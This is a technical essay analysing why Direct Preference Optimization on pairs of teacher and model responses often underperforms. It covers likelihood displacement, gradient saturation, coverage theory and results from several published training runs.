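Suppose the teacher's response is better by 3 units of reward, which corresponds to a 95% preference. At $\beta=0.1$ the ideal log-probability gap between the teacher's response and the model's own is $-80+30=-50$, so even in a perfectly trained model the teacher's response would be $e^{50}$ times less likely. At $\beta=0.01$ the ideal gap is +220, which makes the teacher's response more likely, and at $\beta=0.0375$ the two are equally likely. A developer who uses hybrid pairs with $\beta=0.1$ is therefore optimising an objective whose best solution would almost never produce this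 teacher response.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues define an "undesirable" region of models that have improved on the reference but still rank the pair wrongly, meaning $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}<\delta_\theta<0$. The model in the example, at −60, is in it. They go further and argue that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever the ideal $\delta$ is negative. That seems too strong. Chen and colleagues show that both methods have the same optimum if the dataset records the true share of raters, $\alpha$, who prefer the chosen response:

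$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the result favours the chosen response. But most datasets have a single label per pair, so $\alpha$ is effectively 1 in the DPO loss, and the best margin is infinite. The margin the model actually reaches depends on the shrinking weight and the length of the run, and needn't be close to the ideal value for the KL-regularised objective.

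### Evidence that rankings rarely flip

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and sorted the training pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. In the Pythia run they show in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. The ranking improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

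Saturation predicts this, but the pairs that were hardest to flip also had much longer responses, and a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability whoever wrote it. A model can also improve without flipping many rankings. The DPO version of Zephyr was a good chat model for its time, yet by total probability it ranked only 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly (54% when Chen and colleagues divided by length). Training on a teacher's response can change how the model writes its own answers, and then it hardly matters that the teacher's exact text stays improbable. Saturation is a bigger problem when the response is valuable because of a few specific tokens that the model would not otherwise produce.

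Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs have a negative ideal $\delta$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This is weak evidence about teacher responses, because the responses in their dataset were sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, so one would expect the chosen response to be the less likely one in about half of the pairs. The reward term can't change that proportion much, since it averages 0.20 after division by $\beta$, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 46.69. If the reward model's scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, their average difference of 0.02 would mean that raters prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time, which suggests that the scores are on a different scale.

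Their second experiment is more useful. They made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then trained on the remaining pairs. The share of pairs in the undesirable region was necessarily zero at the start and rose as soon as training began. Many of these pairs stayed there under DPO, but most left under a modified loss that requires an extra margin. The modified loss also produced better models, with length-controlled win rates of 24% to 28% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. However, the damaged models had learned to favour poor answers, so they may not behave like an undamaged model trained on an unfamiliar teacher's responses.

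### The argument that such responses can never be learned

Yang, Luo and colleagues make the strongest claim about unlikely responses, that DPO can never learn them. Their first reason is the infinite KL divergence discussed in the previous section. They also express this as a requirement that the trained model's *support*, the set of responses to which it gives positive probability, lie inside the reference model's. Their second reason is that the gradient shrinks too early. Its weight is 0.5 at the first update, but it drops towards zero once the chosen response's implicit reward becomes large, which happens before the response is likely enough for the model to sample it.

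For a softmax model the KL penalty is finite, and if the trained model gives the response only a small probability, the penalty is also small. Suppose the trained model gives the teacher's response, at −120 under the reference model, a probability of 1% and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then

$$0.01\times(\log 0.01+120)+0.99\times\log 0.99\approx 1.1$$

At $\beta=0.1$, raising the response's probability to 1% carries a penalty of 0.11 units of reward. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of the starting log-probability, so it would be about 1.2 units if the response had started at −1,200. If the response is better by 3 units, a 1% chance of producing it adds only 0.03 units to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.11 penalty, so the ideal model doesn't make the change. At $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is only 0.011, so the ideal model does make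 the change.

A truncated sampler gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. For example, if it considers only the 30 most likely tokens at each position, it cannot produce a teacher response that contains even one token outside the top 30 at its position. But the DPO loss uses the full softmax probabilities, and training can move a token into the top 30.

Yang, Luo and colleagues also hold that the problem is specific to DPO, because reinforcement learning samples its responses from the current model. Reinforcement learning therefore never has to fit a response from elsewhere, but its chance of sampling the teacher's answer here is $e^{-120}$. If the aim is for the model to learn that answer, DPO at least trains on it.

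*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument but adds an error. It claims that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ goes to zero, the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ goes to infinity, so the weight vanishes for strictly off-policy responses. This would be right if $\pi_\theta$ stayed fixed while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ shrank. But the target model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio starts at 1 and the implicit reward at zero, however small $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is. The ratio becomes very large only after training has made the response far more likely.

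The claim about the gradient largely holds as a claim about the speed of learning. Tiwari and colleagues note that the difference in implicit rewards starts at zero however unlikely the responses are, and that the weight *can* saturate after the early updates if the log-ratios grow quickly. A single update is unlikely to be enough, because at $\beta=0.1$ it would have to raise the response's log-probability by about 20, and preference training usually takes small steps. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) places the saturation later, once training has pushed the log-ratio well above its reference value, and addresses it by updating the reference model during training. The time formula shows why this could help. If the reference model is replaced after every rise of 20, four rounds close the gap of 80 in about one ninetieth of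 the time needed with a fixed reference model. However, replacing the reference model also removes the fixed anchor to the model's starting point.

Yang, Luo and colleagues tested their account on 200 image descriptions that GPT-4V had corrected substantially. The average log-probability of the corrected descriptions hardly changed after plain DPO, but rose clearly when supervised fine-tuning on the corrections came first. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence per token along the same descriptions was 0.039 between the plain DPO model and the original, and 0.371 between the original and the model trained in both stages. The model that learned the corrections therefore ended up at a modest, finite distance from the original, which contradicts the argument about support.

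The same measurements support the claim that DPO alone doesn't move the model far. The DPO step moved it 0.039 without the fine-tuning and 0.025 after it. But this doesn't establish that saturation was the reason, because the learning rate was 20 times lower for DPO than for the fine-tuning, which would also keep the movement small. And if the log-probability of a short corrected description didn't rise, its implicit reward can't have driven the weight down. Either the log-probability of the original description fell, or the weight never faded much and the steps were small. A plot of the weight during training would show which happened.

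In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, DPO left Gemma-2-2B, a small model that was among those assigning the lowest probability to the chosen responses, near its original accuracy in mathematics. One would expect this result from early saturation, which slows learning but doesn't by itself make a model worse. Where training on teacher responses damages a model, something else must be contributing.

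### Gradient imbalance

A different explanation for DPO's weaknesses starts from the two halves of the gradient. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the target model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, $p_w$ and $p_l$. The ratio of the two derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial p_w}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial p_l}=-\frac{p_l}{p_w}$$

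The conclusion that DPO concentrates on the rejected response follows only if the chosen response is the more likely one. In the hybrid pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen response's probability is $-e^{80}$ times the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, so by this measure DPO concentrates overwhelmingly on the teacher's response. The measure is questionable, because an optimiser changes parameters, not probabilities. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, at $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

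To estimate the size of the update, they treat each whole response as having one logit, and assume that the gradients of different logits have similar sizes and are nearly orthogonal. A DPO update on a pair then moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability. A rise of 20 in log-probability multiplies a rare response's probability by about 500 million. For the teacher's response, that means going from $8\times10^{-53}$ to $4\times10^{-44}$. Training has raised the log-probability a lot, but the response is still too unlikely to appear when anyone samples from the model.

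Ma and colleagues also analyse responses laid out along a line. The model's probability peaks at one point, the reward peaks at another, and the dataset draws pairs uniformly from the whole line. They prove that the strongest upward push then lands beyond the best response, on the side away from the model. If this were true of DPO, it would be a serious problem for teacher data, but the proof leaves out the reference model. It uses $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ as the current probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, where $p_i$ is the model's own probability for response $i$. In DPO that quantity is $\sigma(m_{ij})$, where $m_{ij}$ is the margin of $i$ over $j$, and it equals one half for every pair at the start. The total push on response $i$ is

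$$w_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[P(i\succ j)-\sigma(m_{ij})\big]$$

and with every $\sigma(m_{ij})$ at one half, this is largest for the response with the highest reward, wherever the model's distribution happens to be. The theorem describes a loss without a reference model, or with one that gives all responses equal probability.

The proposed remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen response's log-ratio by $\lambda$ and the rejected one's by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rejected response's log-probability divided by the sum of the two log-probabilities. On a dataset of safety comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Balanced-DPO scored 0.78 for helpfulness, compared with −0.69 under DPO, and −4.13 for harmfulness, compared with −1.94 (lower is better). For the hybrid pair, however, $\lambda$ starts at $-40/(-120-40)=0.25$. Three quarters of the weight would therefore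 go to lowering the probability of the model's own response and only a quarter to raising that of the teacher's, whereas a developer who wants the model to learn the teacher's answer needs more weight on the teacher's response.

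## Where the probability goes when both responses move

Weight saturation slows learning, but a model gets worse only if probability moves to worse responses. The DPO loss does little to prevent this, since it depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability. Suppose the log-probability of the teacher's response in the running example falls from −120 to −130 and that of the model's own response falls from −40 to −60. The margin is then $0.1\times(-10+20)=1$ and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the teacher's response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

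In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### A model with four responses

Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt. The preference data contain one pair, in which the teacher's response A is preferred to the model's own response B. The other two responses, C and D, do not appear in the data.

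| Response | Before training | A's logit +3, B's −3 | A's logit −2, B's −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (teacher's, chosen) | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| B (model's own, rejected) | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.0005 |
| C (unseen) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D (unseen) | 0.099 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The middle result comes from multiplying A's probability by $e^3$ and B's by $e^{-3}$, then dividing all four probabilities by their new total. B's probability falls by 0.53, of which 69% goes to C, 23% to D and only 8% to A, the teacher's response. Nobody rated C, and the training loss would be the same whether C were an excellent answer or a dangerous one.

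In the last column, the gap between A's logit and B's has also changed by 6 units, so the loss is the same (0.437 at $\beta=0.1$). But the teacher's response is now a third as likely as before, which is called likelihood displacement.

If A's and B's logits kept moving in opposite directions, further training would repair the first case. After changes of +10 to A's logit and −10 to B's, the margin is 2 and A has 98% of the probability. This works only because A started as high as 0.001. At the same margin, a teacher's response that started at $e^{-120}$ would still have negligible probability, and C and D would have received nearly all the probability that B lost.

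The letters are best read as kinds of response, or as candidates for a single next token. Each full-length response has a tiny probability, so suppressing just one frees almost no probability for others. Probability moves noticeably when training on many pairs suppresses a whole class of similar responses.

### The squeezing effect

C and D shared B's lost probability in proportion to what they already had. A gradient step that only pushes down a rejected response $l$ is less even-handed. If $p_j$ is the probability of response $j$ and $\eta$ the step size, the logits change by

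$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad(j\neq l)$$

so the responses that were already likely get the largest boost. With $\eta=1$, pushing down on B takes it from 0.60 to 0.44, and C rises from 0.30 to 0.44. A and D also gain a little.

Now suppose the rejected response is A, which the model hardly ever produces. The step can remove almost no probability from A, but it raises B from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowers C from 0.30 to 0.25 and D from 0.099 to 0.068. This shift of probability from all the other responses to the most likely one is called the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the rejected response is very unlikely and the distribution is already concentrated on a few options, as next-token distributions usually are.

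The effect should therefore be worse in pairs where both responses come from other models, as in most public datasets, than in hybrid pairs, where the rejected response is the model's own. The DPO weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, so it offers no protection at first. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that also take images, describes a related problem with "easy negatives". The loss on these pairs is already small, but the rejected response can still produce a large, noisy gradient. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated gradient, not to preference optimisation itself.

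As expected, DPO runs on small Pythia and Qwen models from before 2025 lowered the probability of chosen responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both, while the summed log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. A model that puts this much probability on its most likely tokens is more likely to repeat itself. Most DPO runs are much shorter, so the effect would normally be smaller.

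Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full explanation of likelihood displacement. The mathematical argument for it considers one-token responses and a model whose internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. In that setting, adding the upward push on the chosen response gives

$$\Delta z=\eta\big[(e_w-p)-(e_l-p)\big]=\eta\,(e_w-e_l)$$

where $e_w$ and $e_l$ are vectors with a 1 in the position of the chosen or rejected response and zeros elsewhere. The terms in $p$, which caused the squeezing, cancel. Only two logits change, by equal and opposite amounts, as in the middle result of the table. The chosen response's logit rises and no other does, so its probability can't fall.

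The objection is correct for one-token responses. In longer responses, however, the cancellation is exact only up to the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the model predicts from different prefixes, so the two pushes act on different distributions. Squeezing can still contribute there, but the one-token argument doesn't prove that it lowers the chosen response's probability. Squeezing may also matter outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a form of on-policy reinforcement learning, and derives a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

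### When the chosen and rejected responses are too similar

Razin and colleagues' own explanation depends on the representations that the fixed-prompt argument holds still. Before predicting a token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. For a pair of one-token responses, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, so every other token's logit changes in proportion to

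$$\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle$$

Preference training can raise the probability of the wrong token. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for how common a word is as a reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ along (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). Per unit of movement, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" doesn't change, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. Because "Never" has the larger negation coordinate, the update moves $h$ away from negation, even though negation is what made "No" the right answer. Training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the logit of "No" up, so the outcome depends on which change is larger.

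Razin and colleagues found something similar when they trained several real models with DPO. Each run used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a pair of one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses or conflicting examples.

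For longer responses, their theory adds up the hidden embeddings at all positions. Let $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ be the embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected response. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_{k'}h^l_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

When the model represents the two responses more similarly, the score is higher and the chosen response's probability should fall further. The formula simplifies the theory by setting many coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, to 1. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data.

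To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it and took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. Higher-scoring groups always had larger falls in the log-probability of the chosen response, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. All these pairs came from other models, so training on off-policy data can either lower or raise the chosen response's log-probability.

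Length biases the raw score. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a pair gets a high score if its rejected response is much longer than its chosen one. The paper therefore filters data with a version of the score that divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

### A refusal experiment with the model's own responses

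The paper's most serious example of displacement used on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, using a judge model to rank refusals above answers and a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

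Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of refusals in general, much as training to prefer "No" to "Never" had done, and raised the probability of answers to the unsafe requests. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals caused the same problem.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but when more pairs were kept, the rates fell again. Another experiment used "gold" pairs, with responses from a range of other models and labels from people. Training on these off-policy pairs made the chosen responses more probable and didn't reduce refusals.

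On-policy sampling therefore doesn't prevent displacement by itself, and two samples from one model may be unusually prone to it because they are so alike. A hybrid pair should be less prone to it, since a teacher's response usually differs more from the model's own. The comparison with the gold pairs doesn't prove this, because those pairs also had different labels and covered a wider range of responses. The models are also old and small. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, given how often DPO has improved chat models.

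Someone building safety data from a model that already refuses reliably should probably drop pairs in which both responses refuse, or at least check their scores before training on them.

### Coverage

So far the question has been why the chosen response might fall. A more general question is what happens to responses that the data don't contain. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. If the trained model gives these two probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

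$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 satisfies it perfectly, with 90% of its output on a response that nobody compared with anything. The KL-regularised objective rules this model out, because its best solution gives zero probability to anything the reference model can't produce.

Xu and colleagues prove that every solution reachable by fitting a reward model and running proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions minimising the DPO loss can't be reached this way. DPO therefore has a larger set of solutions, which Zeng and colleagues warn about. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL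 penalty kept the probability of such responses low.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the argument quantitative through *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the responses that a model can come to produce. They assume that the responses were sampled from the reference model, and measure coverage by the smallest constant $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for all prompts }x\text{ and responses }y$$

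Offline DPO needs *global* coverage, meaning that the bound has to hold for every model $\pi$ that training could produce, because the loss does not restrict the model on responses outside the data. Online RLHF needs only *local* coverage, where the bound has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data, then in both cases the trained model falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The constant $C$ is never larger for local coverage than for global coverage, and it can be much smaller.

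Online training can make do with less because it measures the KL penalty on the model's own samples. Suppose that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model has no penalty and scores at least $-R$, so a model that does better on the objective must satisfy $R-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\ge -R$, which means

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio that can grow indefinitely, and the loss computes it only on the responses in the dataset. If the model starts producing responses outside the dataset, no term in the loss measures the change.

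The counterexamples need a response with zero probability under the reference model, but real language models use a softmax, which gives every response a nonzero probability. Their global constant is therefore finite, but enormous. If the trained model might always produce a response with a reference log-probability of −120, $C$ would have to be at least $e^{120}$, and a bound that large is useless. Song and colleagues point out that the local constant can be very large too. The theory is good evidence about which kind of training is more exposed, but a developer can't use it to work out how many pairs are enough.

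Teacher data also violate the assumption that the responses came from the reference model. Hybrid pairs cover the teacher's responses and a sample of the target model's initial ones, but not what the model may write halfway through training, which could be a mixture of the two styles or something that neither model would have written. Coverage is therefore probably at least as much of a problem with teacher data, but the theorems don't show how serious the problem is.

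Song and colleagues also tested the argument by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unrated samples from the model. On a summarisation task with Pythia 2.8B, this reduced the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. So part of DPO's problem there was that nothing restrained the model's own output. PPO still did better, which they take as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole difference.

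### When it is good for both responses to fall

If neither response in a pair is very good, a model that learns correctly from the pair should become less likely to produce either. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), of which only the first two appear in the data. The printed example gives the features reward weights of 10 and 1, which makes the unseen response the worst of the three. The example works only if the weights are swapped, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. A model can then learn from comparisons of the first two responses that the second feature is valuable, and infer that the third response is better still. If all three start with a probability of one third and $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The model is then much better, even though the probability of the chosen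 response has fallen by a factor of 30.

Simulations show that where the probability goes depends on the responses' features. With 100 responses described by 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of them, both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When the responses had no features in common, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality.

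Language models generalise from one response to another, so some displacement is probably useful. A developer can't tell useful displacement from harmful displacement by looking at the log-probability of the chosen responses. To find out where the probability went, the developer has to sample from the model on the same prompts before and after training and have a judge compare the samples.

### Reward hacking from sparse data

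A response can be in the data and still be poorly covered. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study responses that appear in so few comparisons that chance decides whether they look good. Unlike Song and colleagues, they allow responses from other models, so their setting includes teacher data. They distinguish two kinds of *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect learned reward leads to poor results under the true one.

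In Type I, a bad response looks good because it wins its only comparison by chance. Under Bradley-Terry, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. With no other comparison to offset that win, DPO keeps raising the response's probability relative to that of the response it beat. In Type II, a good response loses its only comparison by chance, and training suppresses it even though the initial model correctly gave it a high probability.

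They prove that both errors can happen in problems with just three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. With at least 10% probability, DPO ends up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward in the Type I example, and more than 0.1 below it in the Type II example, where the initial model was already the best possible. This holds for any $\beta$ and for arbitrarily large datasets, since the extra comparisons can all concern other responses. The rewards and the divergence between the initial and best models are bounded, so the result doesn't depend on the infinities in the coverage counterexamples. Both errors can occur even when the trained model's divergence from the initial model is small.

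The three responses in these proofs have nothing in common, whereas a language model learns about each response from many similar ones, which should average out some of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If the teacher's response is always the chosen one, as in some of the cheaper recipes, every good answer from the target model that ends up in a pair is labelled as rejected. The effect resembles Type II, but the labelling rule causes it, and more pairs of the same sort would only reinforce it.

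### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, combine several of these observations in one account of DPO. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They argue that the gradient on the rejected response comes to dominate, the push on the chosen response fades, and the chosen response then becomes less likely too because the two share many tokens.

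The account uses the same ratio of derivatives as the gradient-imbalance argument and has the same weakness, because the imbalance disappears when the derivatives are taken with respect to log-probabilities. Shared tokens and parameters are a more convincing explanation for why the chosen response's probability falls.

In their simulation, a small network chose among ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first but later lost it to the unseen ones, so a developer who looked only at the early part of the run would have missed the decline. The decline was mildest when both the chosen and rejected responses started out likely.

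Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with four kinds of pair. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from the weaker model Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 marked the answers out of 5, and these are the percentages with full marks:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
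| No preference training | | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13-billion-parameter model's results fit the squeezing effect well. Training made the model worse with both kinds of pair whose rejected response came from another source, but not with pairs whose rejected response was its own. The larger model's results don't fit, because its second-best result came from the pairs in which neither response was its own, which should have been the most harmful.

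Pairs with a dataset solution as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, the closest to hybrid pairs, made little difference to either model. The changes in the table are under one point, small enough to be chance, although Yan and colleagues call this combination detrimental. It seems fairer to say that the model gained nothing from solutions better than its own. When both responses were the model's own, the rejected responses lost probability most slowly and both models got their best results. However, GPT-4 had picked those pairs as the best and worst of eight attempts, with access to the standard solution, so careful selection may account for some of the advantage.

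## What training runs with teacher responses show

Papers often call preference training on teacher responses "unstable". They use the word for several different failures, but rarely for a diverging loss, and the loss usually looks excellent. The same data may help one target model and do almost nothing for another. The margin between preferred and rejected responses may grow quickly while the model's answers don't improve. The win rate may peak and then fall as the model moves away from its starting point. One behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, may get worse while general scores barely change.

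### Training without the model's own chosen responses

In the pilot experiment for WRPO, Yang, Wan and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct did worse after DPO on hybrid pairs than after DPO on pairs of its own responses. They measured the difference in a later ablation. WRPO uses two chosen responses per prompt, one from a teacher and one from the target model, and its loss gradually shifts weight from the model's response to the teacher's. Removing the teacher's response leaves plain DPO with on-policy pairs, while removing the model's chosen response leaves plain DPO with hybrid pairs.

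The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model, which also acts as the judge. A *warm start* is supervised fine-tuning on teacher responses before preference training.

| Chosen responses | No warm start | After a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's and model's own (WRPO) | baseline | baseline (55.9%) |
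| Model's own only | −3.5 | −5.2 |
| Teacher's only | −25.8 | −6.3 |

Without a warm start, hybrid pairs did 22.3 points worse than on-policy pairs. With a warm start, the gap was 1.1 points, which is too small to mean much on 805 prompts.

If the on-policy run matched the published DPO version of the same model, which scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval, the first hybrid run scored about 25.9%. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0% without any of this training, so on that assumption, training on the best answers of ten teachers barely changed the model's score.

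The warm start by itself raised the win rate only from 26.0% to 27.2%, so its main benefit was to the DPO run that followed. The ablation can't separate two possible reasons for that benefit. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning brings the target model closer to the teachers' responses. But they also resampled the model's own responses after fine-tuning, when it had learned to write more like the teachers, which narrowed the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair.

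Training also looks very different on hybrid and on-policy pairs. In runs that started from the same warm-started model and used the same learning rate, the margin reached about 0.2 on on-policy pairs and more than 1.0 on hybrid pairs. Because $\beta$ was 0.01, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities had changed by about 20 in the on-policy run and by more than 100 in the hybrid run. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a loss of 0.60 and a margin of 1.0 to a loss of 0.31, so anyone choosing between the runs by loss would have picked the hybrid run, which had the slightly lower win rate.

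The margin may grow slowly on on-policy pairs because two samples from one model share most of their wording and style, so an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. A teacher's response differs from the model's own in many small ways, and training can use any of them to widen the margin. Yang and colleagues attribute the slow growth to limited exploration, but that doesn't seem right, since offline DPO doesn't explore with either kind of pair. Saturation explains little here, because at a margin of 1.0 the gradient weight is still 0.27, more than half its starting value.

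### One set of solutions, five target models

Whether teacher data help can depend heavily on the model being trained. Tiwari and colleagues saved the solutions that two teacher models produced during reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each problem with both correct and incorrect solutions, they paired one of each. Both responses in a pair come from the teacher, so the pairs are off-policy but not hybrid. They trained five small models on these pairs with DPO at $\beta=0.1$, and separately fine-tuned the same five on randomly chosen correct solutions.

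The figures are percentages of problems solved on the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over eight attempts. "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.

| Target model | Before training | SFT, 4B teacher | DPO, 4B teacher | SFT, 8B teacher | DPO, 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 62.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
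| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, DPO beat fine-tuning for three of the five models. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, which had been trained on a different set of problems from the one underlying the benchmark, DPO beat fine-tuning for only one. Gemma-2-2B's performance hardly changed in either case.

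None of the ten DPO runs scored below the model it started from. Tiwari and colleagues describe the Gemma result as a collapse, but Gemma-2-2B only failed to learn from DPO. Fine-tuning on the same teachers' solutions took it to 18.6% and 13.6%, so it was able to learn something from them. Qwen3-4B's rise to 76.2% is the most impressive DPO result but the least informative about teachers, because the smaller teacher began as the same base model and its early solutions were close to on-policy for Qwen3-4B.

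The evidence linking low likelihood under the target model to poor DPO results comes from a second set of runs, which used the solutions with the highest probability under the teacher. In these runs, DPO fell furthest behind fine-tuning for Gemma-2-2B with both teachers and for LFM2.5-1.2B with the larger teacher. Low likelihood is a plausible cause, but Gemma-2-2B was also by far the worst of the five models at mathematics before training. Each setting was run only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table could reverse with another random seed.

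In the second set of runs, a warm start raised Gemma-2-2B's score with the smaller teacher from 4.3% to 17.1%. With the larger teacher, the warm start alone gave 16.7%, and adding DPO left the score nearly unchanged at 16.6%. This suggests that the gain came from the warm start's fine-tuning, and that making the chosen responses more likely was not enough for DPO to improve the model further.

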